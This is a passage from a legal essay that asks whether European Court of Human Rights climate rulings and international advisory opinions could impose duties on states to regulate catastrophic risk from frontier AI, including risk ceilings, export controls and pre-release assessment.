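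Under the Convention, the host state owes protection to the people on its territory. This limit matters less for a danger that could reach anyone, such as an engineered pandemic. Rules that protected people in Britain from a model built in London would also protect people elsewhere, and a successful complaint by people in Britain could be enough to bring about such rules.

The limit matters much more when the harm falls only abroad. If a developer in London blocked British users from a risky product but sold it in other countries, the foreign victims could not bring a complaint against the United Kingdom in Strasbourg, and people in Britain would have few grounds for one.

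### A state that only uses foreign models

Most member states depend on frontier models built by companies elsewhere and cannot inspect the training. They can set conditions for selling a model locally or for using it in hospitals and power grids, and they can try to block services that ignore those conditions, although they can do little about copies that people have already downloaded. They can also limit the damage from misuse, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and by preparing hospitals for an outbreak. These precautions resemble the adaptation measures that the Court expects alongside emissions cuts.

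Protecting residents from harm at home falls under a state's ordinary territorial jurisdiction, even when the AI model comes from abroad. The model's foreign origin would affect only what a court could reasonably expect of the government, and would not excuse a government that had ignored the risk.

It is less clear whether the state would share responsibility for how foreign companies build the models it imports. *KlimaSeniorinnen* raised a similar question about "embedded emissions", which come from producing imported goods abroad. The judges thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without considering these emissions, but they did not decide how the emissions affect a state's responsibility under the Convention (Abel, 2025, *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change*).

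By analogy, a country whose customers help pay for unsafe training in California might have to use whatever market influence it has, though a small country would have little. The comparison is imperfect because a state cannot undo the emissions from making a product it imports, but it can test an imported model before letting its hospitals rely on it. The case for regulating use at home is therefore stronger than the case for responsibility over training abroad.

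### A state that controls part of the chip supply chain

The Netherlands has an unusual kind of influence over AI because the Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. ASML needs government licences to export its most advanced machines, so the Dutch government can slow chip production in another country by refusing a licence. It has much less control over chips that already exist and how their owners use them.

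This influence reaches much further than the Dutch duty to protect. Someone in Spain or South Korea might be safer if the Netherlands refused a licence, but *Duarte Agostinho* rules out jurisdiction based on a state's ability to help people abroad. People in the Netherlands could complain and argue, under the real-prospect test, that export controls were a reasonable measure that might have reduced the danger to them. But they would have to explain a long chain of events. The machine goes to a factory, perhaps in Taiwan, the factory's chips go to a data centre elsewhere, and a company there trains many models, one of which might prove dangerous. The same factory may also make chips for phones.

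The Court would be unlikely to order an export ban, since in *Fliegenschnee* it declined to require a similarly specific measure, a ban on fossil fuels. A duty to consider the risk before granting an export licence is more plausible. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court found no violation in Norway's licensing of oil exploration, but it relied on the climate effects being assessed later, before production. That assessment would include emissions from burning the oil, much of it abroad. By analogy, the Netherlands might have to assess how exporting ASML's machines could add to the danger at home, though it could still allow the sale.

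### Do similar duties bind other states?

Three other international courts gave advisory opinions on states' climate duties within sixteen months of *KlimaSeniorinnen*. None of the opinions concerned AI. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, but it interprets law that may bind them.

The first came in May 2024 from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg that interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to its *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, so parties to the convention must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. This is a duty of due diligence, which concerns the effort a state makes. The standard is stringent because the harm could be serious and irreversible, and it can be even stricter for pollution that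 crosses borders. A state's obligations also depend on its capabilities.

The Tribunal addressed harm with many contributors by requiring states to assess the cumulative effects of planned activities that may cause substantial pollution. As EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes, the judges addressed only the duties and not the legal consequences of a breach, so they did not work out what would follow if several states failed in their duties. The duties the Tribunal described protect the sea, so it makes little difference to AI safety that China is a party to the treaty and the United States is not.

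The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) published its opinion, requested by Chile and Colombia, in July 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) explains that the judges recognised a climate emergency requiring an urgent and coordinated response, and developed a standard of "enhanced due diligence" for preventing human rights violations. Where many states contribute to the harm, their duties differ. According to the campaign group AIDA's *Opinión Consultiva 32*, states must uphold the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

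An earlier Inter-American Court ruling, from 2017, may matter more for AI. As Abel explains, the court held that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad if there is a causal link between an action on its territory and the harm to their rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took the same approach in 2021. The Strasbourg judges considered both positions in *Duarte Agostinho* and declined to follow them, because their own case law does not recognise that notion of jurisdiction (paragraph 212).

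Under the Inter-American rule, a state that hosts a developer could owe protection to the developer's victims in any country, if the victims could prove the link between the developer and their harm. But the United States and Canada have never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the rule applies to states that host little frontier development. The 2025 opinion also interprets the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which is relevant to the United States as a member of the Organization of American States. AIDA argues that the opinion is an authoritative interpretation for all the organisation's members, but the United States does not accept that the Declaration binds it.

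### The International Court of Justice and customary law

The third opinion, issued in July 2025 by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has the widest reach because it rests partly on customary international law. Custom grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has not joined a particular treaty. It requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

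This too is a duty of due diligence, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The state needs laws, supervision and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. It must assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care the state must take (paragraph 275). The judges also endorsed the 2011 seabed opinion on precaution (paragraph 294). This gives Druzin and colleagues' argument support from a more prominent court, though still only for environmental harm.

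Some governments had argued before the International Court of Justice that when many states contribute to a harm, it is difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The court replied that the unlawful act is a state's own failure to meet its duties, such as the duty to regulate, and not the emissions themselves (paragraphs 427 and 428). An injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without doing so against the others, and it need not prove that the breach caused damage to establish responsibility. To obtain reparation, however, it must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss, which courts must assess case by case.

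The European Court of Human Rights considers causation earlier, because it uses the real-prospect test to help decide whether the state is responsible. Under either approach, the involvement of several states in an AI accident would not by itself excuse any of them.

It is doubtful whether the customary duty in the opinion covers AI, because a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI is not necessarily environmental damage. A better starting point is the older and broader rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". This rule also applies to the United States and China, and could cover a government that knew of a dangerous AI operation and did nothing. But knowledge is hard to establish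 when the danger is still uncertain, and states disagree about how such duties apply even to ordinary cyberattacks.

Any such duty would also be hard to enforce. A customary duty between states does not by itself let individuals sue, as the International Court of Justice made clear in paragraph 111. The court can decide a dispute between states only with their consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction.

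### Which parts depend on climate treaties?

The most precise duties in the opinions come from climate treaties and would not carry over to AI. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told states to consider the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal and the timeline for meeting it. The International Court of Justice held that each party to the Paris Agreement must do its utmost to make its national plan reflect its highest possible ambition. The plans must become more demanding every five years and, taken together, be capable of achieving the temperature goal (paragraph 270). States must also cooperate on concrete emission reduction targets or on a method for determining each state's contribution. No AI treaty sets a comparable goal from which judges could derive such duties.

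The judges' approach to responsibility shared by several states depends only partly on those treaties, because the judges took the rule that one state can answer for its own part from a case about armed conflict in the Congo. That rule is easier to apply to climate change than to AI risk. Scientists can calculate each state's emissions, which states have to report under the 1992 climate convention, but there is no equivalent inventory of national contributions to AI risk. A court also could not simply borrow the "stringent" standard of diligence, because the International Court of Justice justified it by a climate risk that was "indisputably established" (paragraph 137).

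The basic customary duty does not depend on the treaties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the judges rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties take precedence in defining states' obligations. This offers some help to those who argue for a duty over AI, since it shows that the lack of a detailed treaty does not by itself rule one out. They would still have to show that states accept such a duty. For environmental harm, the judges could draw on decisions going back to the 1941 *Trail Smelter* arbitration, about fumes that crossed from Canada into the United States, but AI has no comparable history.

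Pavli's view that Strasbourg came closer than these courts to an obligation of result also rests on a climate goal, net zero by mid-century. But in the same 2026 Verfassungsblog article, he finds a great degree of convergence between Strasbourg and the three advisory opinions. The "due regard" test softens the Strasbourg duty further.

The difference would be much smaller for AI, because states have agreed on no equivalent of that date. A Council of Europe member's duty over AI would therefore be closer to the due diligence that the other courts describe. But its residents would have an important advantage, because they could complain to the Strasbourg court if they met its conditions for bringing a case.

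## Would states have little freedom over AI safety goals and wide freedom over means?

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024, para. 543), the European Court of Human Rights reduced states' margin of appreciation for climate goals but left it wide for the means of reaching them. One of the main grounds for the reduced margin was that states had agreed on a climate goal. The Court would have much less reason to reduce the margin for AI safety goals, because many states have acknowledged that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe but have not agreed on a goal for preventing one. For now, the Court would probably leave governments wide freedom over both goals and means, and look more closely at how they assess the danger and reach their decisions.

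### Why did the Court reduce the margin?

Earlier environmental cases gave states a wide margin over their whole policy. The leading example is *Hatton and Others v. United Kingdom* (2003), in which people living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. The Court found no violation of Article 8, reasoning that national authorities' views deserve special weight on general policy, where opinions in a democracy may reasonably differ widely. It deferred less on procedure, and examined what studies the government had carried out and whether residents had been able to put their case.

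The Court took a similar view of a far more dangerous technology in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a case about a nuclear power station's licence. It called the question of how best to regulate nuclear power "a policy decision for each Contracting State". The case concerned access to a court rather than Article 8, but a government defending its AI policy would probably cite it, because a reactor accident, like an AI catastrophe, may be unlikely and still harm a great many people.

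The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges wrote in paragraph 542 that climate protection should carry "considerable weight" against competing interests because climate change was different. Scientists had shown how it affects people's rights, how urgent it is and how severe and irreversible the consequences could be. Emissions also harm people far beyond the state that produces them, and governments had done too little for several decades.

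That conclusion left open how much freedom a state has. In paragraph 543, the judges gave states a narrow margin over climate goals and a wide one over means. They relied on the gravity of the threat, a general consensus about the stakes, and the commitments to carbon neutrality that states had already accepted.

The accepted commitments probably matter most. The gravity of a threat is a reason for judges to review policy closely, but it gives them no standard to apply, and the Court had left nuclear policy to the states although a nuclear accident would be grave too. When a state has accepted a goal, judges can check whether its targets are consistent with that goal without deciding for themselves how much warming is tolerable. Eckes (2025), in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, defends the reduced margin largely on this basis. In Eckes's account, the judges asked Switzerland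 to justify its policy in light of its own promises and the best available science. A government that promises to prevent dangerous warming and then adopts policies that cannot do so misleads its citizens, which Eckes calls "public climate-washing".

The international goal was less exact than the duty the Court derived from it. Under the Paris Agreement, states aim to balance emissions and removals "in the second half of this century", whereas the Court expects them to work towards neutrality within about three decades. The Court could demand more because it had the IPCC's findings on what a 1.5°C limit requires, and because many states, including Switzerland, had already chosen 2050 as their target for neutrality. A loosely worded goal for AI might therefore be enough if scientists could work out what meeting it would take, but they cannot do that yet.

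The judges also did not enforce the Paris Agreement as such. Kapelańska-Pręgowska (2025), in *Comments on the ECtHR Decision in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz*, stresses that the case did not concern breaches of treaties other than the Convention. The judges used the climate treaties to interpret Article 8 because the treaties showed what states had agreed on. This is mildly encouraging for an AI case, since a non-binding text can show agreement too. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court was willing to use non-binding texts and treaties that Turkey had not ratified if they showed common ground "in a precise area". It would be difficult to show common ground that precise on AI.

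### Which of these reasons apply to AI?

The global reach of the harm applies to AI with little adjustment. Gravity and irreversibility also apply if we consider only how bad the outcome could be, but the evidence that it will happen is much weaker than for climate change. Urgency is harder to assess because rapid AI progress leaves governments little time, but nobody can say how much. On climate, the judges had the IPCC's warning that choices made this decade would have effects for thousands of years.

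The argument from a poor track record is weak for now. Governments began discussing frontier AI together only in 2023, so a court could criticise them for relying on voluntary measures but could not point to decades of failure.

Whether a consensus exists depends on its subject. Governments broadly agree that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm, but they differ widely on how much of AI's benefits to give up for safety. This kind of disagreement led to a wide margin of appreciation in *Hatton*.

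A court could respond by reducing the margin only in part. Paragraph 543 treats a state's "commitment to the necessity of combating climate change" together with the setting of aims, but the two can be separated. For AI, judges could allow states little freedom to deny that catastrophic risk needs a response, while letting each state decide how much risk to accept. This duty would be modest, but a government would breach it by signing a declaration about catastrophic AI risk and then having no policy on that risk. Existing international texts probably cannot support a stronger duty.

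### Have states accepted a goal for AI?

The best evidence of a consensus is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included the United States, China and ten members of the Council of Europe, among them Switzerland. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to build "risk-based policies", but accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration is not binding and contains no goal against which a court could measure a policy, so a government could comply with it by publishing a strategy.

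Governments came somewhat closer to a goal at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which is general and non-binding. In a separate, more specific statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without measures to reduce it. If they had then agreed on such thresholds, a court would have had something like the 1.5°C limit to work with. But neither the Paris summit in February 2025 nor the voluntary declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced any.

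The most definite promise made in Seoul came from sixteen companies. They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. A court could cite this as evidence that thresholds are workable, but it could hardly treat it as a commitment by states, and each company sets its own thresholds.

The UN's scientific panel on AI cannot fill the gap either, because it does not prescribe policies.

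Of these texts, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is designed to be binding, and it is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories but only one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three members must still ratify. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified.

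The treaty's entry into force would not help a court much in setting states' margin of appreciation, because the treaty's goal is too general. Its first article requires activities involving AI systems to be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because that standard itself refers to human rights, it gives a court little guidance on what human rights require of AI policy.

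Some other provisions are more concrete, requiring parties to assess and reduce risks and to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which could leave out the training of a frontier model. Parties can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or to address the risks through other appropriate measures, as Ukraine prefers. The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act. A court could use these provisions to show that states accept a duty to manage AI risks, but not to show how safe AI has to be.

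A state could also set the missing goal itself. Eckes counts both national and international commitments among the grounds for the reduced margin, and in paragraph 428 the judges attach importance to breaches of domestic law. If a parliament put a limit on catastrophic AI risk into law, a court could reasonably hold the government to it. Awkwardly, a cautious state would then face stricter review than one that had never promised anything. Climate law largely avoids this problem because every member of the Council of Europe has joined the Paris Agreement.

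### Which AI measures are goals, and which are means?

Suppose that states did agree on a goal for AI, and that the Court applied the climate approach in full. How closely it examined a policy would then depend on whether it saw the disputed measure as a goal or as a means. Five measures that people commonly propose for frontier AI would probably fall as follows:

| Measure | Goal or means? | How closely would the Court look? |
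|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on catastrophic risk | Goal | Closely |
| Licensing of developers | Means | Lightly at the design, but closely at a complete lack of rules |
| A cap on the computing power used for training | Usually means | Lightly, unless states had adopted the cap as their common target |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | Means, but connected to a duty to assess risks | Closely at whether anyone assesses the risk, lightly at who does it |
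| A pause in development | Means | Lightly |

A ceiling on catastrophic risk is the clearest example of a goal, because it sets how safe people must be and lets states choose how to achieve that. If anyone could calculate such a ceiling, it would be the counterpart of a limit on emissions.

Licensing is a means, but the ordinary rules on dangerous activities, which predate the climate cases, limit a state's freedom over it. A government could choose between permits for each model, permits for each company or a duty to notify the regulator, but it would find it harder to defend having no rules at all. Austria's Constitutional Court described the same limit when it said that even a wide margin does not cover a complete lack of adequate protection or manifestly inadequate measures.

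A cap on computing power is harder to classify as a goal or a means. A limit on any single training run is plainly a means, like a speed limit. Judges should treat even a cap on a country's total computing power as one possible means among others, unless states had agreed to use computing power as their common measure. Campaigners might present a national cap as a target because it resembles a carbon budget. But carbon dioxide itself warms the planet, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the danger. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

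### Could anyone demand a pause?

A pause resembles the measure that applicants sought in *Fliegenschnee*. In May 2021, the environmental group Global 2000 and three individuals asked an Austrian minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels in stages, starting with solid fuels in 2025 and reaching aviation fuel by 2040, or to take other equally effective measures. She replied that trade law gave her no power to enforce an energy transition, and the Austrian courts agreed.

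In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that Article 8 does not entitle applicants to a particular measure from a particular authority under a law of their choice. Maastricht University's *Proving the Obvious* (2026) explains that the judges allowed Austria a wide margin of appreciation because they saw the dispute as one about how the country should reduce emissions, not whether it should.

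The complaint was also poorly supported. Global 2000 cited an official forecast that existing measures would reduce Austria's emissions in certain sectors by only 27% between 2005 and 2030, when EU law required 48%. The judges accepted that the government's own experts expected Austria to miss its target, but they would not find the whole framework inadequate based on one reference to a report. They also gave weight to the group's failure to say it had tried any other legal remedy. *Fliegenschnee* therefore gives little protection to a government whose overall policy is failing, because a better-prepared complaint about that policy could still succeed.

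By analogy, a group that asked the Court to order a pause in AI development would almost certainly lose. It would do better to argue that the state lacked an adequate framework for controlling the danger, and let the government decide whether to impose a pause.

A very strict goal, however, could also limit a state's choice of means. If the law set a very low ceiling on the risk of losing control of AI, and no developer could show that its models met it, a pause would be the only lawful option. A court that insisted on the ceiling would then in effect be ordering a pause. Climate goals leave states more choice, since a country can reach net zero in many ways. Judges would therefore have good reason to be more careful about imposing a strict goal for AI than they were about carbon neutrality, even if they were convinced of the danger.

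### What must a state assess before it approves something dangerous?

The European Court of Human Rights has already made one part of outside evaluation a duty in climate cases, even though outside evaluation looks like a means rather than a goal. *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) concerned ten licences that Norway granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations complained that Norway had not properly assessed the climate effects before granting them.

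The judges held that before a state authorises an activity that may be dangerous in this way, it must ensure an assessment that is adequate, timely, comprehensive, made in good faith and based on the best available science (paragraph 318). For oil and gas production, the assessment must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their legal duties on climate change, and consult the public while all options are still open (paragraph 319).

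This duty would transfer to AI more easily than the reduced margin for goals. The judges based it on their established environmental case law, the precautionary principle, the gravity of the risk and the rulings of other international courts, so it depends less on an agreed target. They also said that people have a right to information about a risk whether or not it later materialises (paragraph 295). That could help applicants who fear an AI catastrophe that may never happen. Those applicants would still have to show a sufficiently close link between the activity and serious harm to people, which was much easier for oil because the science was settled.

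*Greenpeace Nordic* leaves open who must carry out the assessment. In Norway, the oil company itself prepares it before production. The judges accepted this, partly because the law requires the information to be relevant, up to date and sufficient, which they considered an important safeguard against bad-faith assessments. By analogy, a state could let AI developers test their own models if it set strict requirements and people could challenge the results.

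There is a fairly good argument for requiring more than that for AI. Anyone who knows how much oil a field contains can check the company's emissions estimate with simple arithmetic, but checking a developer's safety tests takes access to the model and considerable expertise, and a public summary may omit what matters most. A state that relied on developers' own tests would therefore have to explain how anyone else could find errors in them.

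Norway won the case because the judges were satisfied that it would carry out a full assessment before approving any oil extraction. They agreed with the organisations that the process leading to the 2016 licences had not been fully comprehensive, but a company that finds oil needs further approval before it can extract it. The judges relied on a ruling of Norway's Supreme Court, a recent opinion of the EFTA Court (which interprets European economic law for Norway) and an official assurance from the government. They had some doubts, since Norway had apparently approved several production projects without assessing the emissions from burning the fuel. They warned that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of the assessment.

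A government would find it harder to make the same argument about AI and let companies train models freely as long as someone assesses them before release. Oil does most of its damage to the climate when people burn it, so little is lost by waiting to assess that damage until a company applies to produce the oil. A model can be dangerous before its release, because the developer may use it internally, a thief may copy it, or researchers may lose control of it during testing. An assessment just before release would come too late for those dangers. If the developer intends to let the public download the model, that assessment would also be the last chance to prevent misuse. The closest equivalent of Norway's final approval may therefore be the decision to train a very capable model or to begin using it inside the company.

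### Does a compulsory number reduce the freedom over means?

States may have less freedom over means than the wide margin suggests, because the Court also expects them to quantify their limits. The law scholar Chris Hilson discusses this problem in *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), where he distinguishes two meanings of "carbon budget". In Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, it is a cap that helps the government meet targets it has set for itself. It can also mean a country's fair share of the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit.

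If the judges had the British kind of budget in mind, the requirement is mainly procedural, and each state still decides how ambitious to be. If they meant a share of the global total, courts could eventually use the requirement to rule that governments' targets are too low. Hilson compares this possibility to an "Easter egg", a surprise hidden in a computer game. He thinks the procedural reading is more likely, because the judges connected budgets with the wide margin, but he expects applicants to test the point in national courts.

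Eckes reads the requirement more strongly, as a duty to work out what the state considers its fair share of the global budget and to justify the figure. Eckes argues that politicians would still make the decision, because the Court prescribed neither a formula nor a minimum reduction. Pavli replies in his 2026 Verfassungsblog article that the limited global budget makes some national figure unavoidable.

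Pavli's reply would not work for AI, because there is no known total amount of danger to divide among countries. Requiring a number would also restrict a government's choice of means more for AI than for climate change. Emissions accounts work equally well whether a country closes coal plants or insulates houses. But a regulator can enforce a ceiling on AI risk only if someone can estimate the risk of particular models, so the state would need an extensive testing system whatever else it did. A government might prefer to make developers pay for any damage, or to impose strict security rules without estimating the remaining risk. Such a policy might protect people reasonably well but still fail a requirement to quantify the risk.

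### Would Eicke's objections be stronger for AI?

Tim Eicke, the dissenting judge in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, objected to the reduced margin. He called it a clear break with the way the Court had treated "difficult social and technical spheres" such as aircraft noise, and thought the gravity of the threat and the consensus about it were "wholly inadequate" to justify the change.

He also doubted that the Court could do the work it had taken on. It would have to evaluate a great deal of technical material to judge whether a country's targets reflect the best available evidence. Switzerland's latest report under the climate treaties ran to 297 pages, and a team of 21 experts had reviewed its previous submissions. The Court has no comparable team. Its position would be worse for AI because private companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

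He was also concerned about delay. By the time the Court reviews a law, the state has often replaced it. More than seven years passed between the Swiss women's first request to their government and the judgment. If a complaint about AI took as long, the models that prompted it would be obsolete before the judgment, and the state's rules might be too.

The majority answered in paragraph 412 that courts complement democratic decision-making and cannot replace it, but that democracy also requires respect for the rule of law. Eckes adds that the judges were holding elected governments to their own commitments. They were also protecting long-term interests that elections tend to neglect. The point about long-term interests partly applies to AI, but the point about commitments does not, because no government has yet promised a particular level of safety. Eicke's objection to a reduced margin would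 therefore be considerably stronger in an AI case than in the Swiss one.

Eicke would still have given the courts some role in climate policy. He would have found that Switzerland had denied the applicants access to a court and, "at a push", that it had violated Article 8 procedurally, over public access to information and participation in decisions. An AI case decided on that narrower basis would resemble *Hatton* and *Greenpeace Nordic*. The judges would ask whether the government had studied the danger properly and told people what it knew, but would let the government decide how much risk to accept. This is much less than the Court demanded of Switzerland, but judges could require it now, without waiting for states to agree on a goal.

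## What could serve as a quantified target for AI risk?

The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges doubted that a state could control its emissions effectively without quantifying them. If the Court applied that requirement to frontier AI, governments would need an equivalent of a carbon budget, and no existing candidate is a full equivalent. A ceiling on the yearly probability of catastrophe would limit the risk itself, but nobody can measure that probability reliably. Computing power is much easier to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to how dangerous a model is.

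### How does a carbon budget work?

Warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) on the IPCC's best estimate. Scientists can therefore calculate how much more the world can emit within a given temperature limit. Counting from 2020, the IPCC put this at about 400 gigatonnes for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and about 300 for an 83% chance. The percentages reflect uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

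The Swiss association turned the global figure into a national one. Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's people, so an equal share per person gives it 0.44 gigatonnes for a 67% chance, or 0.33 for an 83% chance. The association calculated that under Swiss policy, which would cut emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, the country would use up the larger budget by about 2034 and the smaller one by about 2030, long before its net-zero date of 2050. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in paragraph 569 that Swiss policy allowed more emissions than even an equal share per person would.

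A date for reaching net zero does not limit total emissions. Suppose a country emits 40 million tonnes a year and promises to reach zero in 30 years. If it cuts evenly, it emits 600 million tonnes over that period. If it keeps emitting at the same rate for 25 years and then cuts evenly to zero in the last five, it emits 1,100 million tonnes. It keeps its promise either way, but the late start causes almost twice as much warming.

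After the judgment, the Swiss government still maintained that there was no agreed method for calculating a national budget. However, it estimated that its targets would lead to emissions of about 0.66 gigatonnes between 2020 and 2050 and argued that this amounted to a budget, according to the *Communication in accordance with Rule 9* that Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz sent to the Committee of Ministers in January 2025. The association replied that this was only what Switzerland planned to emit, and compared the government to someone who takes two of the five slices of a shared pizza and says he is sticking to his own eating plan.

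Experts commissioned by the association and Greenpeace calculated a Swiss budget of 0.26 gigatonnes from the start of 2023, for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Switzerland planned to emit about 0.53 gigatonnes from that date, about twice that budget. The experts based the 0.26 figure on the most generous rule they considered for dividing the global budget. Under the harshest rule, Switzerland had used up its share by 1999.

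A number that a government derives from its own plans cannot show whether those plans are good enough. Hilson's Verfassungsblog article leaves open whether the Court would accept a carbon budget derived this way, though he suspects that it would fall within a state's margin of appreciation. A government that had to set a target for AI would also be tempted to add up what its developers already intend to do and present the total as a limit.

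### Which properties would an AI target need?

Carbon budgets work because emissions have three convenient properties. They add up, since a tonne from a Swiss boiler counts the same as a tonne from a Polish power plant. Authorities can measure them fairly well, largely from records of how much fuel people burn. And they relate predictably to warming, so anyone who knows the tonnes can estimate the effect. The main candidates for AI each lack at least one of these properties:

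| Candidate | Does it add up? | Can a regulator measure it? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the yearly probability of catastrophe | Roughly, while the probabilities are small | No, experts can only estimate it | Yes, by definition |
| Capability thresholds | No | Partly, through tests | Partly, for specific dangers |
| Caps on training compute | Yes | Fairly well | Less and less |
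| Incident rates | Yes | Yes, if companies report honestly | Well for common harms, badly for catastrophes |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | No | Partly, depending on the yardstick | Uncertain |

### Can anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe?

Regulators in other industries already use ceilings on the probability of severe accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per year. Aviation regulators expect any system failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers check a design against such numbers by breaking an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing. They estimate the probability of each step from tests and maintenance records, then combine these probabilities.

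Engineers can check whether the estimates are wrong by comparing them with operating experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year we would expect about two core meltdowns. There have been at least five, counting three at Fukushima.

Researchers are trying to build similar models for AI. One input is how much an AI model helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the central steps of a biological attack, some with access to the AI model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the AI model helps.

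A hypothetical calculation shows how such a result could inform a ceiling. Suppose that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, and that 1 in 100 successful attacks becomes a catastrophe. The model then adds an expected 0.08 successful attacks and 0.0008 catastrophes a year, or 8 catastrophes every 10,000 years. But if the estimates of the number of groups and the share of successful attacks that become catastrophes were both ten times too high, the estimate of added catastrophes would be a hundred times too high.

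The most detailed work so far concerns cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack. They asked experts, and language models that simulated experts, how an AI system with given scores on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They combined the answers in simulations, which give a range instead of a single number. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets.

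The risk of cyberattacks is relatively easy to quantify because they happen often, so researchers can check at least some of the inputs to their estimates against records. There are no records of a large-scale loss of control over AI, and experts disagree about which steps would lead to one. Estimates of its probability therefore mostly summarise people's judgement.

### What would a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 mean?

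Suppose that a state nonetheless sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability that its AI developers cause a catastrophe, and that five developers work there independently. An equal split gives each of them about 1 in 50,000. This works because, for such small probabilities, the chance that at least one of several disasters happens is almost exactly the sum of the separate chances:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 1/10,000

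Some experts think that the actual risk is far higher. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is roughly a hundred times the ceiling.

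The factor of a hundred is only a rough indication of the gap. Hubinger was estimating the risk to humanity, whereas the ceiling covers the developers in one country and would also count catastrophes well short of extinction. The yearly figure also depends on the risk being constant. Hubinger judged current models low-risk, so most of the danger in that estimate presumably comes later in the decade, and a state could meet its ceiling now and be far above it in 2030. Still, if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would be about ten times the ceiling.

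The split between developers also rests on assumptions, though independence is not the most important one. If all five used the same flawed method, their disasters would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than the sum of their individual risks. A bigger problem is that one developer can raise another's risk, for example by releasing models early, which pressures competitors to do the same. A regulator who assessed each company separately could miss this. The five estimates could also share an error that makes them all too low.

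The state could also divide the allowance unequally. Under an equal split, if a sixth company entered the market, the others would have to reduce their risk to 1 in 60,000 each, unless the state had kept part of the allowance in reserve. The calculation also leaves out foreign developers and people who modify downloaded models, so the ceiling understates the risk residents would face.

It is also doubtful whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats it as roughly the highest yearly risk of death that an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public. An extinction risk of that size would expose everyone to that maximum at once. In Switzerland, which has about nine million people, it would mean about 900 expected deaths a year, several times the number who die on Swiss roads. Over a century at that level, the chance of a catastrophe would be about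 1%.

### Could a state limit capabilities or computing power instead?

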